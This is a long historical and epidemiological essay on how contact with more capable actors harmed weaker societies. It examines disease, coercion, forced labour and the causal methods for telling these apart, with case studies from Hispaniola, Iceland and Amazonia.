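# What harms weaker parties when far more capable actors arrive

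## What is a more capable party, and how can the harms of contact be told apart?

Historians and anthropologists use "contact" to mean the start of sustained dealings between societies that had little or no earlier connection. In the best-known cases, one side had ocean-going ships, firearms and a state that could pay for distant expeditions, and the other had few of these or none. The weaker side's population often collapsed, and its people lost their land, their freedom and sometimes their language. The difference in power did not play the same part in all of these harms. A villager who died of smallpox, a labourer who died in a gold mine and a people who bought muskets and used them against their neighbours came to harm in different ways. Many readers nevertheless attribute all the harm to the difference in power, and people make the same argument about visitors from space and, lately,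 about artificial intelligence.

### European expansion from 1492 to 1914

Most of the evidence comes from four centuries of European expansion. Christopher Columbus, sailing for Spain, reached the Caribbean in 1492, and Spaniards soon settled Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. Between 1519 and the 1530s, small Spanish forces with many Indigenous allies overthrew the Aztec empire in Mexico and the Inca empire in Peru. The Portuguese settled the coast of Brazil, and in the 17th century the English, French and Dutch founded colonies in North America and the Caribbean. European and American traders shipped some twelve million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic before the trade ended in the 19th century. Most of the mainland American colonies were independent by the 1820s, but settlers governed them and kept taking Indigenous land.

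Large-scale European conquest came later in Asia and Africa. Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498, yet for about 250 years Europeans there held mainly ports, forts and islands, and had to bargain with local rulers. Large-scale conquest began in Bengal after 1757, under the British East India Company. Britain landed its first convicts in Australia in 1788 and made New Zealand a colony in 1840. In the last decades of the 19th century, European governments divided nearly all of Africa among themselves. By 1914, Ethiopia, Japan and Siam (now Thailand) were among the few states outside Europe and the Americas still independent.

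Dates like these make contact look more sudden than it was. In Marquette County, Michigan, archaeologists have dug up iron scissors, lead shot, kettle fragments and glass beads, with radiocarbon dates that average to the 1630s. Indigenous traders may have brought these objects there before any European arrived. The archaeologist Jessica Yann therefore divides contact in the Great Lakes into four overlapping kinds (Michigan State University, *Rethinking “contact”*, 2026). In "encroachment", only goods arrive. In "entanglement", a few Europeans are present but have little power. "Symmetrical interaction" covers the years of fort-building, when every side had to compromise, and "shatter zone" covers the wars after 1750. In *Culture Contact or Colonialism?*, Silliman (2017) argues for a sharper distinction between contact and colonialism. The distinction matters for any question about causes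 because two societies can deal with each other for generations before one rules the other, and sometimes neither ever does.

### Why "more capable" and not "more advanced"

Astronomers who look for signs of technology beyond Earth, a field known as SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), have debated what to call the stronger side. They long wrote of "advanced civilizations". In 2018 a committee of four astronomers, an anthropologist and a historian reviewed the field's vocabulary in *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (Wright, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018). They advised against "advanced" because it echoes old theories that ranked human societies upward from "primitive" by "ill-defined and ethnocentric measures". They preferred that writers name the technology they mean and its scale, for instance how much energy a society commands.

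Kathryn Denning, the anthropologist on the committee, explains in a chapter for NASA that those theories, as 18th- and 19th-century writers in England and America presented them, described fixed stages from savagery through barbarism to civilization and gave the "civilized" a convenient justification for ruling everyone else. Social scientists have since abandoned the scheme. Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017), in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, find that it persists in science fiction, where kindness tends to rise along with technology. They cite a scientist in the film *Mars Attacks!* who assures the American president that the Martians must be peaceful because their technology is so far ahead.

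Four scholars of Indigenous studies challenged the same assumption when Breakthrough Listen, a large SETI project, asked them for advice. In *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement*, Atalay, Lempert and colleagues (2021) wrote that a culture that excels at one thing, such as long-range signalling, need not be ahead in anything else. Three of the four, Shorter, TallBear and Lempert (2023), later added in *First contact with aliens could end in colonization and genocide* that Columbus and other explorers thought the people of the Americas less advanced because they lacked writing, and that this belief led to decades of servitude. That probably overstates its influence, since the colonists wanted labour whatever they thought about writing, but the belief did give them a useful excuse.

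Rankings also depend on the measure used. Neilson, an astronomer from the Mi'kmaw First Nation, prefers to compare societies by how long they last in *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026). Indigenous peoples have lived in Australia for at least 60,000 years and in North America for more than 15,000, while the civilization built on radio and its successors is about a century old. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the age of a people against the age of a technology, but it shows that calling a society "advanced" means nothing unless the measure is specified.

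Differences in power are still real, and they matter when two parties meet. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011), a scenario analysis, considers what benefit or harm aliens could cause and concludes that humanity would almost certainly lose a fight with them. A capability gap, in this narrower sense, is a large difference in two parties' ability to produce, fight, organise or predict. It implies no judgement of worth or intelligence, and it varies with the task and the place. The English who landed from the *Mayflower* in 1620 came from a society with cannon and ocean-going ships, but more than half of them died within six months, as Wright and Oman-Reagan note, and the Wampanoag taught the colonists how to farm and hunt the local food.

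A gap in capability also doesn't determine what the stronger party wants. Ćirković (2008) argues in *Against the Empire* that a very capable society might perfect what it has at home instead of spreading, because the urge to fill every available niche comes from natural selection rather than from intelligence itself. This is guesswork about aliens, but Earth offers at least one large example. Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He took fleets far bigger than Columbus's across the Indian Ocean, fought occasionally, and left no overseas empire. A single voyage can also have mixed aims. The Royal Society sent James Cook to Tahiti in 1768 to observe Venus and, according to Shorter and colleagues, forbade any colonial business, while the Crown ordered him to map and claim territory on the way home.

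### Four pathways to harm

A pathway is a way in which the stronger party's arrival causes harm to the weaker one. Disease is the pathway that depends least on anyone's intentions. Its carrier can be weak, friendly or a neighbour who has never seen a European. The worst form is a virgin-soil epidemic, an outbreak in a population where nobody alive has encountered the disease before. Almost everyone can fall ill at once, leaving few people well enough to fetch water or bring in the harvest.

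Coercion means getting what one wants by force or the threat of it, through acts such as killing, enslavement, forced labour and removal from land. Institutional domination is lasting rule through laws, taxes, property rules and offices that the ruled cannot change. It ultimately rests on force, but much of the damage happens without open violence, through a tax that people can pay only by leaving their own fields, or a land title that they cannot defend in a foreign court. It deserves separate treatment because it can last for generations after conquest.

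The remaining category is unforced harm, which comes from the capability gap alone. It follows from goods, tools or trade that the weaker party took up without being compelled, such as spirits, guns, or cheap cloth that puts local weavers out of work. It can be hard to decide whether a party was compelled, but economists have a helpful concept, the outside option, which is what a party can still live on if it refuses a deal. If soldiers burn a farmer's crop and the farmer then agrees to work for wages, the agreement belongs under coercion because the soldiers destroyed the farmer's outside option. A village that buys muskets because the next village has them also has a worse outside option than before, perhaps fatally so, but the harm counts as unforced because no outsider took that option away by force.

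### Direct and enabling causes

The capability gap is one of the four pathways, but it also makes the other three possible. Without ocean-going ships, neither the Spanish nor the germs they carried would have reached Hispaniola. This makes it hard to tell which pathway caused a given harm. Lawyers face the same difficulty when they decide who caused an injury, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* is a good guide to their tests.

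The simplest is the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This test is too broad, because the capability gap almost always passes it, but so do the trade winds. Another test counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the harm. This is an improvement because one then has to list the other conditions, which included ships and steel but also someone's decision to force other people to dig for gold.

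Some legal theorists give such decisions special weight. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone wrongfully blocks a path, forcing a walker onto a more dangerous route along a canal, and the walker falls in. The injury is the fault of whoever blocked the path. But if a passer-by deliberately throws the walker into the water, most people would attribute the injury to the passer-by. The capability gap is something like the walk along the canal. It is a direct cause of unforced harm to the weaker society. In conquest and forced labour, where somebody chooses to do the harm, the gap is an enabling cause that made the harm possible and probably easy to inflict.

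Critics find this rule vague and suspect that judges use it to present decisions about liability as findings of fact. The criticism has some merit. An enabling cause may still be the best thing to act on, just as anyone who wants to prevent drownings has reason to fence the canal as well as restrain the passer-by. But the distinction can be tested. If the gap merely enables coercion, there should be cases where the gap was large, the stronger party did not coerce the weaker one, and the weaker party came through fairly well. If stronger parties nearly always coerce weaker ones, the distinction has little practical value.

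Two pathways can also threaten the same people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a patient with a terminal disease who dies first of an accidental morphine overdose. The overdose caused the death, even though the disease would have killed the patient later. Similarly, if slave raiders killed the people of a village a year before smallpox reached the district, the raiders caused those deaths, even if smallpox would have killed half the villagers. Pathways can also combine, since starvation and overwork make a labourer less likely to survive measles. A claim that disease accounts for nine tenths of some population loss and violence for one tenth therefore depends on how the historian classified deaths like these.

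### Comparing cases

Historians can't rerun 1492 without smallpox. For questions about the past that can't be tested in a laboratory, *Natural Experiments of History*, by Diamond and Robinson, recommends comparison, particularly natural experiments, in which similar groups differed in one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome studied. Scientific American's *Doing Science in the Past* quotes Jared Diamond's advice to compare, preferably with numbers, systems that are alike in many respects but differ in the factor of interest. One of his own comparisons is between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, which share an island but have very different governments.

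The harms of contact can be told apart mainly through three comparisons. The first uses cases with a large capability gap but without another suspected factor, such as new diseases or conquest. If the weaker party still suffered badly, the gap itself may have caused the harm. The second uses cases with the other factor but no gap, such as an epidemic among people no stronger newcomer had reached. The third compares the same society before and after a factor arrived, if the date is known. The table shows which factors were present in six situations suited to these comparisons.

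| Case | Large capability gap | New or long-absent disease | Coercion by outsiders | Imposed institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 1707–09 | No | Yes | No | Danish rule, already centuries old |
| New Zealand before 1840 | Yes | Some | Little | No |
| New Zealand after 1840 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan from 1853 | Yes | Little | Mostly threats | Partly, through treaties |
| Hispaniola from 1492 | Yes | Yes, from a disputed date | Yes | Yes |
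| Amazonia, 20th century | Yes | Yes | In some groups | In some groups |

Iceland had disease without the capability gap. In Japan and early New Zealand the gap was present with much less of the other factors, and the two New Zealand rows allow a before-and-after comparison. On Hispaniola all the factors were present within a generation, so although it is the most notorious case, it is one of the least useful on its own for identifying causes.

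Real cases always differ in more than one factor. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had tens of millions of people, a working government and high literacy for its time. Those advantages may explain both why no foreign power conquered it and why it did well afterwards. If so, it did well because of them and not because it escaped conquest. Comparing New Zealand before and after 1840 avoids this problem, but much else changed after that year, above all the number of settlers.

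### Which cases survive in the record

The cases that historians can compare are an unrepresentative sample. Some societies vanished before anybody wrote about them, and the archaeological evidence is thin. Denning quotes the archaeologist Robert Hall on Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi that people lived in for at least six centuries. Archaeologists had explored less than a quarter of one per cent of the site, and Hall compared drawing firm conclusions from it to studying the United States Congress through one wastebasket. If the worst-hit peoples left the fewest traces, the surviving cases make contact look milder than it was.

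Other gaps in the record distort it in the opposite direction. Silliman observes that archaeologists favour first encounters over the later colonial centuries, even though the later archives are richer. He argues that this habit cuts living Indigenous communities off from their own past. Readers who encounter a people only at the moment of disaster will assume that they died out. Yann warns that excavators who do not know what to look for can miss the signs of Native persistence. At the Cloudman site in Michigan, researchers had mistaken a native copper knife of another type for a Native copy of a French clasp knife. Chemical analysis of the glass beads also dated the site's European goods to between 1670 and 1700, about four decades later than previously thought.

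Anyone who works from a list of conquests drawn up from memory will also overrate what a capability gap can do by itself, because successful expeditions tend to be more famous than failed ones. Hernán Cortés, who took the Aztec capital in 1521, is far better known than Pánfilo de Narváez, who marched into Florida in 1528 with about three hundred men, similar weapons and the backing of the same king. Four members of Narváez's expedition reached Mexico alive, eight years later.

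## Why did so many people die of disease after contact?

Historians disagree by a factor of ten or more about how many people lived in the Americas in 1492, but few doubt that infectious disease was the main reason so few of their descendants were alive a century later. Smallpox, measles, influenza, typhus and several other common Old World diseases had apparently never crossed the Atlantic before. The usual explanation, that the people of the Americas had "no immunity", combines at least five different claims, some much better supported than others. Which claims are right affects how responsible the newcomers were for the deaths. Their conduct could raise or lower the death rate if it depended on food, rest and nursing, but if heredity fixed it, just as many would have died whoever arrived and however they behaved.

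### How large the loss was

Nobody took a census of the Americas before Europeans came. Colonial officials began counting decades later, when many people had already died, so scholars estimate the earlier population from tribute lists, baptisms, reported army sizes, ruined houses and the amount of food the land could have grown. Their totals for 1492 range from about 8 million to 112 million, according to *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003), a review by the historian and physician David S. Jones. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber reached 8.4 million in the 1930s, and his critics objected that he had ignored epidemics that arrived before the first European observers. One of those critics, Henry Dobyns, put the losses from such epidemics at more than 95 per cent and scaled up later counts to reach 112 million. His total isn't evidence for a 95 per cent loss, because he assumed that loss when calculating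 it.

Scholars have drawn very different population estimates from the same records. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas wrote that Hispaniola had 4 million people when Columbus landed. Koch, Brierley and colleagues note in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (2019) that modern estimates based on his report range from 60,000 to 8 million. To estimate the population of the Americas in 1492, they added together 119 regional estimates in every possible combination and took the middle of the resulting totals, 60.5 million. Half of the totals fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. For 1600 they used the median of the published totals, 6 million, which implies a fall of 90 per cent.

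This is probably the best single figure available, but it is less certain than it looks. Koch and colleagues gave careful and careless studies equal weight, so their range measures how much scholars disagree, and any error that most scholars share would also affect the result. Estimates of the loss in individual studies range from 31 to 96 per cent. A population can also fall by 90 per cent without epidemics killing nine people in ten. Jones points out that it will shrink about that much in a century if it loses only 2 or 3 per cent a year because deaths exceed births. In some places the collapse was obviously faster. John Smith found the New England coast well populated when he sailed along it in 1614, but in 1619 Thomas Dermer found old, empty village sites there.

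DNA gives a partly independent check. After a population shrinks, its descendants share long stretches of DNA from the few ancestors who had children. Geneticists use these stretches to estimate past "effective population size", roughly the number of people who passed on their genes. Castro e Silva, Ferraz and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* for seven groups in South America and Mexico, and found an average decline of 90.4 per cent over the last 20 generations. The close match with Koch and colleagues is partly luck, because this is a simple average of figures that range from 59 per cent on the Pacific coast of Peru to 99.5 per cent among speakers of Uto-Aztecan languages in northern Mexico. Collen, Johar and colleagues collect other genetic estimates in *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*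 (2022), including declines of 96 per cent for the Huilliche-Pehuenche of southern Chile and 57 per cent for the Tsimshian of the north-west coast.

These figures also leave out the peoples who died out completely, though some family lines survive outside Indigenous communities. Indigenous groups in southern Brazil and Uruguay keep less than 5 per cent of the pre-contact variation in DNA that passes from mother to child, according to *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations* (Tavares, Llamas and Bisso-Machado, 2026). The paper also finds some of the missing lineages in neighbours of mixed ancestry, but none of this DNA can show what people died of.

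### The virgin-soil argument

The historian Alfred Crosby gave the virgin-soil epidemic its modern definition in 1976, describing the people it strikes as "immunologically almost defenseless". But he attributed the deaths mainly to circumstances such as malnutrition, social chaos and the lack of exposure in childhood. He concluded that environment could probably explain any special susceptibility Native Americans had. Later writers who repeated his definition mostly left out this conclusion. Jones singles out Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), which attributes the deaths to a lack of both acquired and genetic resistance.

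Jones objects that nobody is defenceless in this sense. Apart from people with rare inherited disorders, every human can fight viruses and bacteria, so anyone who writes "no immunity" has to specify what was missing. He also suspects that the phrase is popular because people find it comforting to think that biology doomed the victims and nobody is to blame. White doctors in South Africa once used the same theory to explain tuberculosis among African miners, which drew attention away from conditions in the mines. That history shows that people can misuse the theory, but it can still be true, and only the evidence on each mechanism can settle the matter.

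### Inherited resistance and genetic uniformity

Natural selection could in principle have made Europeans more resistant to disease. If a disease kills children for many generations, those with protective genes leave more descendants, as happened with the sickle cell trait, which protects its carriers against malaria. Some evidence suggests inherited differences in susceptibility to tuberculosis. The Yanomami of Amazonia caught it at unusually high rates and with unusual symptoms, and in one Indigenous family in Canada a gene variant raised the risk tenfold. But the Yanomami's heavy load of parasites could explain their weak response equally well. For measles, the evidence is against inherited differences, since the immunologist Francis Black found that isolated Amazonian peoples responded normally to both the disease and the vaccine.

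The timing also casts some doubt on the idea that Europeans had inherited resistance. Jones thinks that smallpox and measles reached Europe only in the second or third century AD, probably too late for selection to have changed Europeans much by 1492. Collen and colleagues prefer a date some 700 years earlier, but note that both diseases kept killing many Europeans until vaccination. Ancient DNA hasn't settled the question. Among First Nations people in Canada, several variants of one immune gene became much rarer after Europeans arrived. New diseases may have selected against these variants, or the variants may have become rarer by chance as the population shrank. Inherited resistance remains possible for tuberculosis, but it is little more than a guess for the other diseases.

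The argument from genetic uniformity starts from a better-established fact, which is that Indigenous Americans descend from small founding groups and have low diversity in the genes for HLA molecules. These molecules display fragments of a virus on the surface of an infected cell so that immune cells can recognise them. Black proposed that the measles virus adapts to each patient's HLA molecules, so it does more damage in a uniform population, where the next patient is likely to have similar ones. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Koch and colleagues find no evidence that genetic differences caused the more severe epidemics.

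### Acquired immunity: Iceland and Sweden

People who survive smallpox or measles rarely catch it again. In a large population these diseases never die out, so nearly everyone gets them in childhood, when many viral infections are milder and parents who have already had the disease can nurse the sick. Adults there are protected because they had these diseases themselves, not because they inherited resistance. If a disease is absent for a generation, much of that protection disappears, even among Europeans.

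Iceland had only about 50,000 people, too few for smallpox to persist there. The disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, without any conquest, and Jones estimates that it killed 18,000 people, or 36 per cent of the population. That percentage is consistent with the 1703 census count of 50,358, reported in the official *Hagskýrslur um manntöl* (1960). The Human Mortality Database's *About Mortality Data for Iceland* also gives about a third. Other estimates are lower. *How deadly was smallpox?*, published online by the British Society for the History of Medicine, gives "over a quarter". Koch and colleagues list 20 to 25 per cent, so even by the lowest estimate, one Icelander in five died within about two years.

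*What is the case fatality rate of smallpox?* (Schneider and Davenport, 2025) compares Iceland with 18th-century Sweden, where smallpox circulated constantly and mostly infected children. The disease killed 8 to 10 per cent of those who caught it in Sweden and, by the paper's revised figures, 43 to 55 per cent in Iceland. Both peoples were Nordic, so inherited resistance can hardly explain a difference of roughly five to one. Poverty may explain part of it, because Icelanders depended on hay for their cattle and bad summers brought famine. But the main difference was that in Iceland adults were as susceptible as children and whole households could fall ill together.

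Lack of acquired immunity is the best-supported biological explanation, but it doesn't cover every disease. Influenza changes enough to reinfect people who have already had it, and most bacterial infections leave little lasting protection. Skeletons show that tuberculosis was already in the Americas before Columbus. Jones suspects that pneumonia and diarrhoea, which are less visible in the records than smallpox, may have been the leading killers.

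### Several infections, hunger and too few nurses

Iceland faced one disease in 1707, whereas at least eight major ones reached the Americas over a century or more. If each of the eight kills 30 per cent of the people still alive, about 6 per cent of the original population is left (0.7^8). Koch and colleagues use this reasoning to explain how the loss could reach 95 per cent when the Black Death, a single disease, killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europeans. The calculation assumes that the population never grows between epidemics, which needs a separate explanation.

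People can also have more than one infection at once. Measles suppresses part of the immune system and leaves the patient more vulnerable to tuberculosis, and in 1918 many influenza patients also had bacterial pneumonia. Nobody knows how much such combinations added to the death toll in the 16th century. One of the worst epidemics in Mexico may not have come from Europe. Koch and colleagues list a mortality of 80 per cent for the outbreak of 1545–48, which people in Mexico called *cocoliztli*. Collen and colleagues attribute it to a strain of *Salmonella* native to the region. If Collen and colleagues are right, the virgin-soil argument doesn't apply to that epidemic, and the hunger and upheaval after the conquest become more likely explanations.

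When most of a village is sick at once, hunger and a lack of nursing can make a survivable illness fatal. Survivors who missed the maize planting or the autumn hunt go hungry, and hunger weakens their immune systems before the next infection arrives. Lack of vitamin A makes measles deadlier. When smallpox reached the Mandan of the upper Missouri in 1837, they had been short of food since the previous winter, and cold rain kept them inside their crowded lodges. Some people were also badly nourished long before contact. In the cities of ancient Mexico and its neighbours, life expectancy was 21 to 26 years, about the same as in medieval European cities.

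Bad conditions also killed people of Old World descent. About 80 per cent of the English colonists at Jamestown, Virginia, died between 1607 and 1625. Among soldiers who caught measles, more than 20 per cent died in the American Civil War and 40 per cent during the siege of Paris in 1870–71. The soldiers' deaths are imperfect evidence for the effect of hunger and crowding, because men who catch measles as adults have usually not had it as children. But they show that European ancestry gave little protection when people were infected late and in miserable conditions.

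Death rates also varied widely within the Americas. On the coast of Peru, about one person remained for every 58 who had lived there before contact, compared with about one for every 3.4 in the highlands. Jones takes such contrasts as evidence that social conditions did much to determine how many people died. Altitude could instead explain the difference in Peru, because malaria and intestinal parasites do best in warm lowlands. Jones's comparison of two Maya communities is more convincing. More people died at Lamanai, where Spanish control was heavy, than at the more isolated Tipu.

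### 117 epidemics in Amazonia

Evidence from the 16th century can't separate these causes much further. Modern Amazonia is more useful, because outsiders reached many small societies there within living memory and often recorded how many people died. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles data on 117 epidemics that struck 59 societies between 1875 and 2008 and killed more than 11,000 people. Measles, influenza and malaria accounted for three quarters of the recorded diseases. The median epidemic struck in 1965, in a population of 180, and killed 32 people, or 18 per cent, within a year. Mortality averaged 25 per cent a year and ranged from under 1 to 97 per cent. The average covers only periods with a recorded epidemic, and mild outbreaks may have gone unrecorded.

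These societies are far too small to keep measles circulating. In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett found, from records of English and Welsh towns, that measles persisted only in cities of more than about 250,000 people. In a village of 180 it infects nearly everyone, runs out of hosts and disappears, sometimes for so long that hardly anyone with immunity is still alive when it returns. The same society can therefore suffer something very close to a virgin-soil epidemic more than once.

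Epidemics became less deadly as time passed after the first sustained peaceful contact. Walker and colleagues fitted the curve

y = 0.26 × e^(−0.036x)

where x is the number of years since contact and y is the share of the population that dies per year of epidemic. At contact the curve gives 26 per cent. After 10 years it gives 0.26 × e^(−0.36), or about 18 per cent, and after 50 years about 4 per cent, so mortality halves roughly every 19 years. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.19, which means that time since contact explains only about a fifth of the variation and the curve predicts any single epidemic badly. The calendar year had a separate effect. The statistical model gives 24 per cent for a contact in 1963 and predicts 10 per cent for one in 2015.

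Genes change too slowly to explain much of an improvement that happens within one or two generations. Acquired immunity and better health care can explain it, although Walker and colleagues can't determine how much each contributed. The evidence from after 2000 is also limited to four epidemics, all with mortality under 5 per cent. Two of those were hepatitis, which rarely kills.

Surviving populations also grew back quickly. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied censuses of the 238 contacted Indigenous societies in Brazil. In the 24 groups with suitable counts, the population fell by an average of 43 per cent after contact and reached its lowest point after 8.6 years. Most surviving groups then grew by 3 to 4 per cent a year, among the fastest rates on record for any human population. At 4 per cent, a group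 that has lost 43 per cent of its people regains its old size in about 14 years. Some of the growth came from immigration and from groups merging. Some came from births, because most epidemics kill mainly infants and old people and leave many survivors of childbearing age.

The rebound is less encouraging than it sounds, because the sample includes only societies that survived. About three quarters of the Indigenous societies known in Brazil died out after colonization began. Much of the loss also came before peaceful contact. Twenty-two groups with earlier population estimates had been 5.5 times larger an average of 45 years before that contact. Germs from neighbouring peoples probably killed some of those who disappeared, and violence killed others. Still, if small groups can recover this fast, one wave of disease can't by itself explain why Indigenous populations elsewhere stayed low for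 generations. Either new epidemics kept coming, or something else, such as forced labour or the loss of land, held back recovery.

### What medical care at contact achieved

Kim Hill, who co-wrote the study of 117 epidemics, reached several groups within weeks of contact. When outsiders contacted a band of 25 Northern Aché in Paraguay in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists fed the sick and injected antibiotics when respiratory infections turned into pneumonia. One person died. A missionary family that contacted 35 Aché at Puerto Barra in 1979 stayed and kept caring for them, and none died of contact-related disease. At the average mortality of 25 per cent, an epidemic would have killed about 15 of these 60 people.

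Sixty people are a small sample, and Hill, who worked on such contacts, is hardly neutral. The cases in which care stopped are better evidence. Foreign missionaries looked after the Yora of Peru for up to six months, then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks. In another Aché community in 1975, Catholic missionaries provided care for a year, and many people died when the missionaries took a holiday. These deaths followed the loss of nursing care, not a change in the patients' genes.

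Hill concludes that deaths can come close to zero if a prepared team provides treatment around the clock and stays for years. Good intentions are not enough, since some missionary contacts, such as those with the Zuruahã in 1978 and the Zo'é in 1982, led to many deaths. Hamilton and colleagues found no link between how fast a group grew after its population crashed and its distance from roads or towns. This doesn't show that medicine is ineffective, because a nearby town does little good if nobody from it comes to treat the sick. Whether outsiders should seek such contacts at all is a separate dispute.

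### Intention and prevention

Smallpox reached the Inca empire before its conqueror, Francisco Pizarro. In Fiji in 1875, chiefs returning from meetings about a treaty with Britain carried measles with them. Friendly relations could even make matters worse. The French Jesuit Jérôme Lalemant noticed in the 17th century that deaths were highest where the missionaries had been most welcome and had baptized the most people. Columbus would have carried much the same germs if he had been gentler, so in this respect disease did not depend on what the stronger party wanted.

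Sixteenth-century Europeans had no vaccines or germ theory, and they couldn't have stopped most of the epidemics even if they had wanted to. They had far more influence over whether infected people recovered. War, slavery and missions that crowded people together left fewer of them with the food and rest they needed to recover. Europeans could have left people enough food and time to look after their sick, which takes no medical science, but nobody can say how many lives that would have saved.

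By the 20th century, the societies whose roads and missions brought new diseases into Amazonia could also treat them, so they could have prevented most of these deaths. At least half of the 117 epidemics struck in 1965 or later, when antibiotics and a measles vaccine already existed.

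## How much of the population loss came from violence, forced labour and removal?

On Hispaniola, most of the population was gone before anyone recorded an epidemic. The first smallpox outbreak in the island's records began in December 1518. In 1514, officials had counted the Taíno, the people of the island, to divide them among the colonists as workers, and found only about 26,000. Even if just 60,000 people lived there in 1492, the lowest modern estimate, more than half were gone by the time of the count. Either a major epidemic went unrecorded or something else was killing people.

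### Gold and food on Hispaniola

Livi Bacci (2003), in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, blames forced labour and the upheaval that came with it for the collapse of Hispaniola's Taíno population. He estimates that the population was most likely 200,000 to 300,000 in 1492. About 60,000 Taíno were left in 1508 and fewer than 34,000 in 1510. He based his 1492 estimate on evidence including how much food the island could have grown, how much gold the Taíno dug, and the 362 chiefs listed in the 1514 count. Because the office of chief was hereditary, there had probably been about as many chiefs in 1492, each at the head of a village of several hundred people.

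Under the encomienda system, favoured colonists each received the labour of a number of Taíno, and about a third of the able-bodied men worked in the gold mines for up to ten months a year. The Taíno grew what they ate and stored little. Livi Bacci gives an example for 1502, when a new governor arrived with 2,500 settlers. He assumes 150,000 Taíno, 12,000 of them in the mines, and 3,000 Spaniards who each consumed as much as three Taíno. The other 138,000 Taíno grow 138,000 rations, but the island needs 159,000. If the Spaniards and miners get full rations, everyone else gets about 15 per cent less than they need. Livi Bacci puts the cut at 36 per cent, but his formula seems to count some of the food twice. Even a 15 per cent cut would be dangerous for people with so little stored.

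The result depends heavily on the starting population. With 1.5 million Taíno, the same demands would have taken less than 2 per cent of the food. Higher estimates of the island's population in 1492 make it harder to blame the loss on a few thousand colonists, and make disease look like a better explanation.

Births fell too. Children under 14 made up only about 10 per cent of the Taíno in 1514, whereas a population that was replacing itself would have had a third or more. Miners spent most of the year away from their wives, and officials split many villages between different masters. Two towns had only eight Taíno women for every ten men, probably because Spaniards had taken the others as concubines. Those women's children were not counted as Taíno, so part of the recorded loss was not due to deaths.

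The pace of the decline also fits this explanation. If there were 150,000 Taíno in 1502, the population fell by about 14 per cent a year over the next six years, more than twice as fast as in the decade before, when few Spaniards were on the island. But the 1502 figure is an assumption, and some witnesses said the worst losses came much earlier.

### Was there an earlier epidemic?

The main objection to Livi Bacci is that sickness may have arrived with Columbus's second fleet, which brought about 1,500 Europeans in 1493. *Sickness, Starvation, and Death in Early Hispaniola* (Cook 2002) draws on letters by Columbus that surfaced in the 1980s. In one, Columbus wrote that several Taíno he had taken to Spain as interpreters died of smallpox around the time the fleet left Cádiz. The fleet's physician reported that only two of the seven Taíno aboard survived the voyage. Someone on those ships could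 have carried the virus ashore.

It is only a possibility that the interpreters brought smallpox to the Taíno in 1493. The crossing took two months, long enough for infected interpreters to die or stop being infectious unless they had passed the disease on, and no document mentions smallpox among the Taíno in 1493 or 1494. Cook acknowledges the lack of records and suggests that the Spaniards were too sick themselves to write about other people's illnesses. That is plausible for the first winter but much less so for the next twenty years, when friars, officials and colonists argued at length about why the Taíno were dying and mostly blamed the gold mines and the encomienda.

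Hunger is much better documented. Columbus wrote in the mid-1490s that it had killed more than two thirds of the people in Cibao, the gold-bearing region. Colonists were seizing food or taking it from the fields, but they were dying as well. The chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo thought that at least half of the Spaniards died in the first three years, and Las Casas wrote that more than 1,000 of the 2,500 settlers who came in 1502 died soon after landing. Like the colonists at Jamestown, most of these settlers must have had smallpox and measles as children, so a virgin-soil epidemic can't explain their deaths.

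Cook also cites the colonist Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, who told a royal inquiry in 1517 that Taíno women married to Spaniards ate well, slept in beds and did no hard work, yet most of them had died. Ayllón added that villages without mines lost as many people as villages with them. If he was right, mine labour can't have been the main cause of the population loss. But he wanted the Crown to make the encomienda permanent, so he had good reason to clear it of blame.

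The Franciscan Pedro Mexía told the same inquiry that 20,000 Taíno would grow to 100,000 in twenty years if the Crown freed them, and would shrink to fewer than 2,000 if it didn't. The growth he predicted was unrealistic, since it would have required an increase of more than 8 per cent a year, but he was right about the decline. Smallpox killed almost a third of the remaining Taíno within weeks of its arrival, and in 1548 Oviedo doubted that even 500 were left.

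Some sickness probably went unrecorded before 1518, and Livi Bacci allows for it. But many witnesses were looking for a cause of the collapse, and they would have had to miss an epidemic big enough to explain it.

### Slavery beyond Hispaniola

Reséndez (2016), in *The other slavery*, extends the argument well beyond the Caribbean and holds that mass slavery did more damage than epidemics. The Spanish Crown had outlawed the enslavement of Indigenous people in much of the Americas, but colonists practised it for centuries as an open secret, in silver mines and later in private homes. For Hispaniola, Reséndez relies on the same chronology as Livi Bacci. *Hidden Servitude*, the Common Reader's review of the book, gives the decline as 3 million people to 26,000 by 1514. The 3 million figure weakens the argument, because 3,000 colonists could hardly have worked or starved that many people to death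 in twenty years. The case that slavery did more damage than disease is stronger if the island had a tenth as many people.

Reséndez also points out that Europe's population recovered after the Black Death and the Caribbean's never did. *Taíno genocide*, an encyclopedia article, quotes his conclusion that slavery "has emerged as a major killer". The Brazilian groups that Hamilton and colleagues studied grew back quickly, which gives the comparison some support. But plague kept returning to Europe, and many regions took a century or more to recover, while the Taíno were almost gone after fifty years. Forced labour is the best explanation for why the population of Hispaniola didn't recover before 1518, but elsewhere repeated epidemics could also have prevented recovery.

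"A major killer" is therefore easier to defend than "the main killer", at least for the Americas as a whole.

### The Jemez Pueblos

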